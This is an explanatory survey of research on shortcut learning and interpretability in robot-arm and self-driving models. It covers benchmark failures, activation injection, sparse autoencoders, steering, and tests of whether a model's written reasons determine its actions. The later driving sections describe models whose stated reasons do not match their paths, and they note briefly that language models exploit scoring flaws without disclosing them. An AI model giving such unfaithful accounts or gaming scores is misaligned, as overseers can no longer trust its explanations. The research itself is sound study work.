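A probe trained to detect whether the agent was pacing in a cycle scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The researchers take this as a sign that the network does not represent whether it is pacing, though a simple probe could have missed the information. The network might therefore have the information to describe the pushes it will make over the next 50 steps, but not to explain why it was pacing.

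## Robot arms that replay remembered movements

The Sokoban network builds its routes from the boxes and walls on the current board, but a robot arm that learned from demonstrations may not use the current positions of objects to choose its movements. If an object was nearly always in the same place in training, the arm can succeed by repeating the movement that reached it there.

This would explain a puzzle about vision-language-action models. Many of them succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. But Grant, Zhao and Wang report in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) that a model which reliably puts a can of soup in a basket may drop the can off the table when the basket is moved five centimetres to the left.

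### High scores that depend on the layout

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from slight differences in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects further. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, then failed every task. The success rate of a stronger successor, π0.5, had been between 92% and 98%, depending on the group of tasks, and fell to between 8% and 38%.

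In one example, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed on empty air. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the arm's path. Each result is a single example, but a remembered movement would explain all three.

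In other tests, performance drops less severely. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting and the layout of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 74.2% of the time with altered layouts, but only 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% when the arm started in a different position.

Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. In *ΔWAM* (2026), the best model reaches 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and π0.5 scores about two points lower, but large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult.

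### Success without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also gave five models an empty instruction. The table shows their success rates on two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, empty instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
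| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

In the Object group, the objects on the table usually indicate the task. The ten tasks in the Goal group share one scene, so a policy needs the instruction to choose among them. A policy that always did the same task in that scene would succeed about one time in ten, which is close to the best results in the last column.

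*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a version of π0 modified to follow language more reliably. The modified model succeeded on 96.2% of Object tasks and 5.4% of Goal tasks when every instruction was replaced by "do something".

SmolVLA, the smallest of the five, failed without an instruction even when the scene made the task obvious. But a version trained on a different benchmark succeeded on 82% of easy tasks with an empty instruction, compared with 85% with the correct one. So how much a policy relies on the instruction depends on the training as well as the model.

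A policy can ignore redundant instructions without harm, but ignoring an unusual one can make it do the wrong thing. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Why the demonstrations allow it

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes these failures to the structure of Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many developers use to train robot models. The collection contains over a million recorded episodes, so a shortage of data does not explain the failures. It combines many smaller datasets from different laboratories, each with little variety in scenes, camera angles and tasks, and little overlap with the others. The background alone can therefore reveal which dataset an episode came from, and so which tasks are likely.

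In a simulated scene, the researchers asked three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task from another dataset. In a test with a real robot, the team trained π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

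Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly an irrelevant feature v, such as the viewpoint, goes with a relevant one u, such as the task. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each fully determines the other), is:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here C is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies within each dataset, in bits, and measures how varied the tasks and viewpoints are. If each dataset has one task filmed from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the value is 1. If each has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so C is 12 and the value falls to 0.25.

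More variety helps less than this fall suggests. In both examples, the policy can still tell from the viewpoint exactly which of the two datasets it is in, and this gives it one bit of information. The value falls only because more about the task remains unknown. Overlap between the datasets removes the link between viewpoint and task. If both datasets contain the same tasks and viewpoints in the same proportions, the viewpoint gives no information about the task.

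This analysis explains why a shortcut is available but not why policies rely on images more than words. Xing and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, and that networks learn the larger difference first. They support this with an analysis of linear models, which are much simpler than robot policies.

### Making a visual shortcut less useful

Models trained on the same demonstrations can differ in how often they take shortcuts, so the data don't fully explain the behavior. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl that went with the viewpoint in training than to the bowl in the instruction. When the viewpoints differed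 most, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of attempts and SmolVLA in none.

They then tried a training method called task scrubbing. It adds a classifier that learns to identify the task from the model's image features, and it trains the visual part of the model to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing the image features, so the policy does better by relying on the instruction, which stays the same. The table gives averages over three training runs.

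| Model | Shortcut rate, before → after | Success with swapped viewpoints, before → after | Success with usual viewpoints, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

SmolVLA's first row shows that a policy can avoid the wrong bowl and still fail nine times in ten, so a low shortcut rate doesn't mean the policy succeeds at the task. The average for π0.5 combines two runs that largely stopped taking the shortcut with a third that still took it in about 90% of attempts.

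The method also worked on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background always matched the side. When the researchers swapped these cues, one version of SmolVLA followed them every time. After task scrubbing, it followed the instruction every time.

After task scrubbing, a newly trained probe could still identify the task from the image features. The policy apparently stopped depending on this visual information, even though it was still present.

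Developers can use this method without naming the misleading cue, but they need to know how strongly to apply it. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength for each model partly by checking how well the model did with swapped cues, so they needed examples of the situation they wanted to prepare for. They tested the method only on pairs of tasks.

A simpler remedy is to penalize the model for attending to the image. With this penalty, the researchers' measure of language's influence rose above 90% in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of attempts and π0.5 in 79%. The amount of attention a network gives an input is a poor guide to how it uses that input, as the importance maps of the Pong agents also showed.

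### A memory that works as a clock

Some tasks require a robot to remember what it has done. Suppose a robot has to press a button after picking up a cube for the third time. The table looks nearly identical before the second and third picks, so the current image does not show how many picks the robot has made. Its policy therefore needs a memory, and one common design stores 32 camera frames spaced evenly over the episode, each stamped with its time.

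Such a policy can learn to count seconds instead of picks, as Zhang and An found in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026). They made a simulated robot pause twice for five seconds without changing anything on the table. Its successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and in nearly all the failures it pressed the button too early. All 34 episodes that required two or more picks failed.

To check that the interruption itself was not the problem, the researchers repeated the pauses but stopped the clock and kept the frames from each pause out of the memory. Success returned almost to normal. In another test, they added no pauses, left the frames unchanged and multiplied the time stamps by 1.5. Success fell to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made extra picks. Changing the time stamps identifies the shortcut precisely because it affects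 only the suspected cue, and reversing the change reverses the errors.

The shortcut is available because demonstrators work at a steady pace and rarely pause. In the training data, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed picks 89% of the time.

A policy trained without time stamps still fell to 21 successes when the robot paused, because frames from the pause took up places in the memory. Adding pauses to the training data did not help either, and made the policy worse at counting.

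Changing the memory worked better. When the robot and the scene returned to an earlier state, the researchers collapsed that stretch of memory into a single frame. In a second counting task, where the robot made empty grasps in the air, this raised success from 13 to 43 out of 50 without retraining. The method can mistake a real repetition for an idle stretch, because the robot also returns to the cube between picks. It also relied on exact information from the simulator, whereas a physical robot would have to detect such stretches from its own sensors.

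### Playing one task's activity into another

The tests so far changed what the robot saw or remembered. Grant and colleagues instead changed the network's internal activity, in a procedure they call activation injection. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert turns the result into movements. The experiment had three steps:

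1. Run task A successfully and record the activity in the action expert at every time step.
2. Place the robot in scene B and give it the instruction for task B.
3. At each time step, overwrite the activity in the action expert's last two layers with the recording from task A.

The arm might look for a cup in the new scene if the recorded activity represented a task such as picking up the cup, but it should go to where the cup used to be if the activity represented a movement. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's movements were closer to those for task A than to those for task B. It completed task B in 2.6% of episodes.

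The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm, using a soft toy task and a blocks task. When they injected activity recorded during the blocks task, the arm did that task in all 26 trials, despite being instructed to move the toy. When they injected the toy recording during the blocks instruction, the arm did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the failures, it first reached for the toy but did not grip it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials. Injecting random activity of the same strength produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 trials.

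They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper and released there. If another block was in that spot, the arm picked it up.

### What the override rate counts

The figure of 99.6% is an override rate. For each step t, the researchers compared the injected movement with the movements from ordinary runs of A and B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for movements in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

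$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B})$$

$$\text{override rate} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\right]$$

If the movement at a step has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B, the step counts towards A. If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.60, the step is a near-tie and is left out of the calculation. Leaving out near-ties makes sense when they are rare, as they are for π0.5 (0.3% of steps), but for X-VLA they make up 60% of steps.

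| Model | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | not reported |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

X-VLA's first figure covers fewer than half of the steps, although it looks as decisive as π0.5's. GR00T's result also depends on the measure. Its rate was 6.7% when judged by the velocity of the robot's hand, with near-ties included.

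A high rate does not show that the arm followed A's whole path, because the rate was still 87.0% in one test when the researchers played the recorded steps to π0.5 in shuffled order. On a stricter measure, which compares complete paths, π0.5 was closer to A in 87.0% of 338 episodes, but in only 11 of 24 episodes on the longest tasks.

A rate near 50% means the movements favoured neither task, since random activity produced rates of 45.5% to 50% in π0.5. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, with rates of 78.6% when the researchers overwrote its action expert and 25.6% when they overwrote its vision-language model. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. However, its software also limited them to overwriting only part of each layer's output, so the lower rate may come from a weaker intervention.

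### Does the arm do this undisturbed?

The injection experiment's numbers are weaker evidence about π0.5's normal behaviour than they appear. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Almost no computation remains after that point, so the current scene has little chance to influence the movement.

The action expert produces movements by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. In one check, Grant and colleagues reused both the noise and the activity from task A, and the network output exactly the movements of task A. They also reused the noise in the physical trials, so the arm was in effect playing back a recording. Any recording would send the arm to the old position, wherever the object was.

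When the object was moved and the policy ran with the ordinary instruction and no injection, the physical arm reached for the object's new position. The researchers therefore conclude that the injected activity caused the arm to reach for a fixed position. They still present the experiment as explaining the failures on altered benchmarks, which goes further than the evidence allows.

In a more informative variation, the researchers blended recorded and live activity in π0.5. With 25% recorded activity, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and with 50%, 34 of 35 did. At 50%, the live half still came from the current scene and could have steered the arm away from task A. But they blended the activity in two successive layers, so the recording probably had more than half the influence by the end.

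The better evidence for remembered movements comes from tests that do not alter the network. Zhou and colleagues report that arms kept reaching for an object's original location after it had moved. Grant and colleagues found one LIBERO task in which π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one batch, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 layouts in the neighbouring batches. Such gaps suggest that π0.5 does not locate objects reliably, though its 38% success rate with moved objects suggests that it does more than repeat movements. It seems to rely partly on remembered positions, to a degree that depends on how its developers trained it for the particular robot and tasks.

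The coin and maze agents also learned to go to a place instead of an object, but they found new routes to it. An arm that repeats a movement may not be pursuing any goal, even a wrong one.

### The instruction is present but outweighed

Grant and colleagues used probes to show that the models still process instructions even when they can succeed without them. The probes classified the type of instruction each model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy from activity in its late layers. This information had little effect on behaviour when the scene already indicated the task.

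The researchers also tested whether such information can guide the policy by trying to supply a goal directly. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited the vision-language model's activity early in the process. They used the Goal tasks, where the scene does not reveal what to do.

| What π0.5 received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
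| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler and a direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random direction | 6 of 150 |

The direction is the average difference between the activity under the true instruction and under the filler. This intervention is more convincing than the injection into the last layers, because the rest of the network still had to compute the movement. Similar edits worked in three of the other four models. The edits show that the instruction can control which task the policy does, at least when no other instruction competes with it. Repeating the edit with the object in a new place would show whether the policy looks for the object or repeats a movement.

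To trace how the scene comes to outweigh the instruction, Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction from reaching the action positions, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the activity towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers, but in models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

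None of these policies outputs text when it acts, but the result suggests how a report could be wrong. If developers added a text output to the model that grasped the soup, it could easily report that it was picking up the salad dressing, because those words are in its instruction and can probably still be decoded from its internal activity. Robot models that write out reasons before they move could make the same mistake.

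### Sparse autoencoders and steering by features

The probes described so far look for something a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without being told what they are. It is a small network that rewrites another network's activity x as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activity from that list. *Llama Scope* (2024) gives the basic form:

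$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. People then name a feature by looking at when it is active.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these networks on five robot models and matched features to 79 concepts, such as "open", "push" and "bowl". They kept only the 64 strongest features at each position. Depending on the model, switching off a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of tests. The researchers take this to mean that each concept is spread over several features.

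An autoencoder can reconstruct a policy's activity closely and still lose information the policy needs to work. One type averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 movements that the model plans at a time. It captured more than 95% of the variation, but when the researchers ran the robot with the reconstructed activity, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With a version that treated each movement separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

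*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the same tool to failures. Many of the features it finds keep one meaning in episodes that the autoencoder did not train on. Some become active when the gripper is about to close on a black bowl.

Researchers can also steer a robot by strengthening or weakening such internal signals. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this first, using single neurons instead of an autoencoder. They compared each neuron's output weights with the model's vocabulary and selected groups whose closest words related to "fast" or "slow". In OpenVLA, the simulated arm moved 27.73% further on average when they strengthened the "fast" group than when they strengthened the "slow" group, though the effect ranged from negligible to large. The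 neurons had kept these meanings from the original language model, even though robot training had rewarded only correct movements.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, aimed for the smallest change that would keep a quantity such as the arm's height within limits. A linear probe with weights W reads the quantity as ξ̂ from the activity. If the reading is above the limit ξ_max, the method adds:

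$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

When the reading exceeds the limit, the method lowers it exactly to the limit. It does nothing while the reading is within range. In simulation and on a physical robot, π0.5 kept to the limits more often with this method and could still do its tasks, using about 1% more computing time.

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5 toward success, which is a more complex property than speed or height. They recorded the model's activity in up to ten successful and ten failed attempts at each of 15 altered LIBERO tasks. They then trained linear classifiers to tell successes from failures and used the classifiers' weights as steering directions. Steering raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%.

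Steering recovers an ability that the policy already has but uses unreliably. The researchers chose tasks on which the unsteered policy succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time, because the method requires examples of both success and failure. They also used trial and error to find the best strength for each task and, sometimes, to decide whether to add or subtract the direction. This means a direction can improve a robot's performance before anyone understands what it represents.

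A shortcut in the training data also makes it difficult to name a feature correctly. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location are confounded in every feature learned from such data. A feature that researchers label "black bowl" may respond to the bowl, to its usual place, or to the movement that reaches that place, and researchers have to move the bowl to find out which.

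## Do a driving model's stated reasons determine where it drives?

Some driving and robot models write out their reasons before they move, so developers can read an explanation as well as watch the behaviour. A prominent example is Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA, which opened a new version, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026. The Chinese news site 钛媒体 (2026) reports in *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型* that the model's outputs, including a written chain of reasoning, are meant to help developers verify driving decisions. The written reasoning can help with this only if it is connected to the decisions, and researchers have tested that connection in earlier Alpamayo models and several others.

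### How the text and the path are connected

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving model to describe the scene, justify what it is about to do, name a manoeuvre and output a path, in that order. The manoeuvre is a pair of labels from a fixed list, one for speed (such as "yield") and one for steering (such as "lane keeping"). The path has 24 points, one for every quarter of a second. Alpamayo models instead write a single sentence, for example that the car should nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. A second network then turns the language model's internal activity into a path.

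Let o be the observation (the camera images and the car's own motion), z the text and a the path. The probability of a given text and path is:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The model writes its text from the images, then produces a path from both the images and the text, so it can follow the text, ignore it, or combine it with the images. Imitation training rewards text that resembles the example text and a path that resembles the human driver's. A model can do well at both without using the text to produce the path.

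### Two standards of faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if the observation can affect the path only through the text. With z₁ for the scene description, z₂ for the justification and z₃ for the manoeuvre, this means:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\;p(z_2 \mid z_1)\;p(z_3 \mid z_2)\;p(a \mid z_3)$$

Under this definition, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the image calls for going straight. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any useful driver, because the label "lane change left" does not contain the position of the lane or the distance to the obstacle, and the model needs the image to draw a sensible path. Researchers can still use the definition's requirement that changing the stated reason should change the action to match.

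Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the statements are consistent with the image, with each other and with the path. Anyone can judge this from the output, without intervening. Foutter and colleagues use five checks:

1. The scene description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
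5. The path does what the justification claims.

Each check R scores 1 or 0, and the output is consistent only if the product of all five is 1.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the car's lane, and the car in front has just pulled out around it. The model writes that the tree is in the way, the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. It names a lane change, and the path moves into the next lane. The output passes all five checks, but the policy may have learned to copy the car in front, as in the earlier braking example. An output can therefore be consistent without being mechanistically faithful.

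It is necessary, provided that the policy uses words in their ordinary sense. If the model writes "lane keeping" and changes lanes anyway, the text did not determine the path. (A policy that always steered left after writing "right" would depend on its text and still fail the checks.)

Foutter and colleagues propose removing the tree from the image. A faithful policy should then stay in its lane. This test would detect a policy that copies the car in front, but not one that reacts to the tree in the image and writes the explanation as a by-product, because that policy's text and path would both change. Detecting the second policy requires leaving the tree in the image and changing the text.

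### Changing the text but not the scene

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four driving models. They rewrote the decision in a model's own text, for example by swapping left and right, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table shows the average shift in metres for three of the models on the same set of scenes.

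| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

The fourth model, ORION, did not respond to the rewritten decision any more than to a paraphrase.

Rewriting the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, and moved its endpoint by about 2.1 metres. The text therefore influences the path but does not determine it. The test may underestimate that influence in normal driving, because the rewritten reason contradicts the images and a policy that uses both will only partly follow it. However, the figures measure how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new text described.

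The content of AutoVLA's reasoning had little effect on its path. Deleting the reasoning text, or replacing it with meaningless filler, moved the path further than any change to the decision stated in it. When the model wrote that it would go left or right, the path still went that way in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could influence both the text and the path.

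The Alpamayo models did far worse on direction. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is close to chance. This comparison is probably unfair to them, because Manalu and colleagues counted only which side the path ended on, and their published examples from Alpamayo-1.5 describe small nudges within the road. A car that nudges left on a road curving right will still end up on the right.

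The team also erased the objects the models had named in their reasons. The new text no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre.

In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change when the researchers swapped in rationales that called for contradictory behaviour. They tested only one scene, so this result does not conflict with the average shift that Manalu and colleagues measured. The study also found almost no correlation (−0.1) across 13 models between how well they answered questions about causes in a driving scene and how accurately they predicted the driver's path.

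### What the path can depend on instead

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) identifies what determines a driving model's path if its stated reasoning does not. The researchers trained models on about 50,000 samples of real driving. These models received camera images and a written record of the car's speed, recent positions and route, then wrote their reasoning and a path.

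| Condition | Driving score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Normal | 92.56 |
| Contradictory decision inserted into the reasoning | 92.39 |
| Trained without images or reasoning | 92.92 |
| Trained without speed, recent positions or route | 54.56 |

The models appeared to be continuing the car's existing motion. To test this, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the recorded positions, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every sample they inspected from one model, the text still gave correct reasons for the original manoeuvre while the path went the other way.

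This is stronger evidence than a drop in score, because we can predict from the supposed strategy which way the path will go wrong. It is less certain how far this applies to other models, because continuing the present motion often works well over three seconds, and Song and colleagues gave their models that motion in an especially easy form to use.

Good driving is also not evidence that a model used its stated reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in a simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters.

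### Better paths without better reasons

According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5's path was more sensitive to every kind of change to the stated decision. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the link between text and path, though it did not reliably improve the text.

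Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator looked at the camera image and the two models' explanations, and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which model's path was closer to the human driver's, sideways and along the road.

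The sideways position improved most reliably when the new explanation was better than the old one, but it also improved when neither explanation fitted the scene and when the old one was better. When the two explanations were similar, position along the road improved about equally whether or not they fitted the scene. The older model did better in only one category, where the explanation had changed but both versions were wrong.

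These results show that a better path is not evidence of a better explanation, but they are weaker evidence that the path does not depend on the text. Reinforcement learning could have taught the model to carry out the same decision more accurately, which would improve the path without changing the words. Some categories also contained few samples, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

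If a driving model is rewarded only for its path, it has no incentive to explain that path correctly. The same problem arises when language models exploit scoring flaws in written tasks without mentioning them.

### A critic that looks for contradictions

Foutter and colleagues then tried rewarding consistency directly. They trained a vision-language model called Pinocchio as a critic to estimate the probability that an output passes each of the five checks.

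Its training data consisted of 40,000 outputs in four equal groups: explanations of human driving written by Google's Gemini model, outputs from the team's own driving model, outputs in which the researchers had replaced one part with the same part from another scene, and outputs in which Gemini had inserted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every output on all five checks. For the second check, it was told to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. This differs from the check's formal definition.

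Four people labelled 100 of the outputs to check Gemini's judgments. Leaving out ties, Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%, a measure that gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases.

The driving model's reward combined the path error with the critic's five probabilities:

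$$r = -\,\text{path error} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e(\text{consistent})$$

Another term rewarded the correct format. If the critic gives each check a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.0, which lowers the reward as much as 4.5 metres of extra path error would. A single clear contradiction can therefore outweigh good results on the other four checks.

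The researchers trained the model on driving in the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini again judged consistency.

| Training | Outputs passing all checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for matching a reference explanation and path | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward for path accuracy and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

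The faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% that the paper reports are percentage points over the two rewards in the middle rows. The advantage over the reference-matching reward came from the links between text and path. The path matched the justification in 71.1% of outputs, compared with 64.8% for the reference-matching reward. The scene description fit the image more often with the reference-matching reward (76.9% against 69.2%).

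Part of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences, because Gemini supplied both the labels that trained the critic and the final scores. Gemini was also instructed to count a justification as consistent with any path if it was too vague to make a definite claim about movement. A model could therefore raise its score by writing less specific reasons.

The team also rewarded the model when its path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre, which is closer to the strict definition. Only 43.9% of the resulting outputs were consistent, about the same as with the reward for path accuracy. But this reward was designed to make the path depend on the text, and a consistency score does not measure that dependence. Rewriting the text, as Manalu and colleagues did, would be a better test of both this model and the one trained with Pinocchio.

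### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to unexpected hazards. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming car or a fallen cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether the text identified the hazard and stated a suitable reaction, whether the path changed suitably, and whether the text and the path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

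| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's claim that the response is 1.6 times as strong is based on rates of 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes and three, which are too few to establish a difference. The path responses, in 21 scenes for the Pinocchio-trained model and about 10 for Alpamayo-1.5, are better evidence of an improvement.

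Even the Pinocchio-trained model may not have relied much on its text. Its path responded suitably in 21 scenes, but its text fully identified the hazard and stated a reaction in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded without a matching explanation. Some of those responses may be random variation between paths, and some of the texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely. Still, we would expect this pattern if the image affected the path directly.

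### Choosing actions that match the plan

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and reject actions that do not match its text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated robot arm in *Do What You Say*. Their policy, a version of π0, writes a list of steps, notes which ones it has finished and states the next one. On familiar tasks its written plans were reliable, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. For example, the arm might grasp the cream cheese when the stated step was to pick up the soup.

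Their method has three steps:

1. The policy generates ten possible sequences of movements for the current step of the plan.
2. A simulator plays each sequence forward until the policy would next write something.
3. GPT-4o receives the starting image, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

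On familiar tasks, the method succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, success fell to 45%, more than 17 points above the next-best method. The predictions were unusually accurate because they came from the same simulator as the tests. A physical robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. The method also can't help if none of the ten sequences achieves the step.

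The researchers call a policy faithful if its actions produce the outcome in its plan. Faithfulness in this sense makes the plan a better guide to what the robot will do, but does not show what caused the movements. Suppose the plan is to grasp the soup, and the policy ignores this text but grasps the soup by chance in 30% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An accurate checker would nearly always find a movement that matched the plan, even though the policy ignored the plan when generating it.

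The text influences the combined system, because GPT-4o would approve different movements if the plan were different. That may be enough for many safety purposes. But the plan states what the robot will do next, not why, and checking outcomes cannot detect a false reason for the right action.

### Reasoning without text

Some researchers doubt that text is suitable for controlling movement. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) points out that one written step can cover many movements, so it gives little guidance about the next movement. Words are also poor at expressing exact positions and forces. In cars, reasoning models must also work within the computing power and response time available on board, as NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) notes.

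In *Continuous Reasoning*, the robot model produces a series of "thoughts" before it acts. Each thought is a list of numbers that the model never turns into words. To make the thoughts useful, the researchers train the model alongside a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's weights. The copy receives the thoughts in a shared code and must use them to predict the correct movements.

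This raised average success on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark of altered robot tasks, from π0.5's 58.0% to 64.0%. Success rose most where a remembered movement would fail, from 26.8% to 39.3% with moved objects and from 24.8% to 37.1% with changed tasks. The model also outperformed π0.5 on two physical robots.

The copy's success shows that the thoughts contain information another model can use, but not what that information is. It also doesn't guarantee that the thoughts determine the movements, because the part that generates movements still receives the camera images. Manalu and colleagues could swap "left" for "right" in written reasons and measure the result. To run a comparable test on unlabelled numbers, researchers would first have to find out which numbers represent left and right, for example with probes like those that decoded the Sokoban network's plan.

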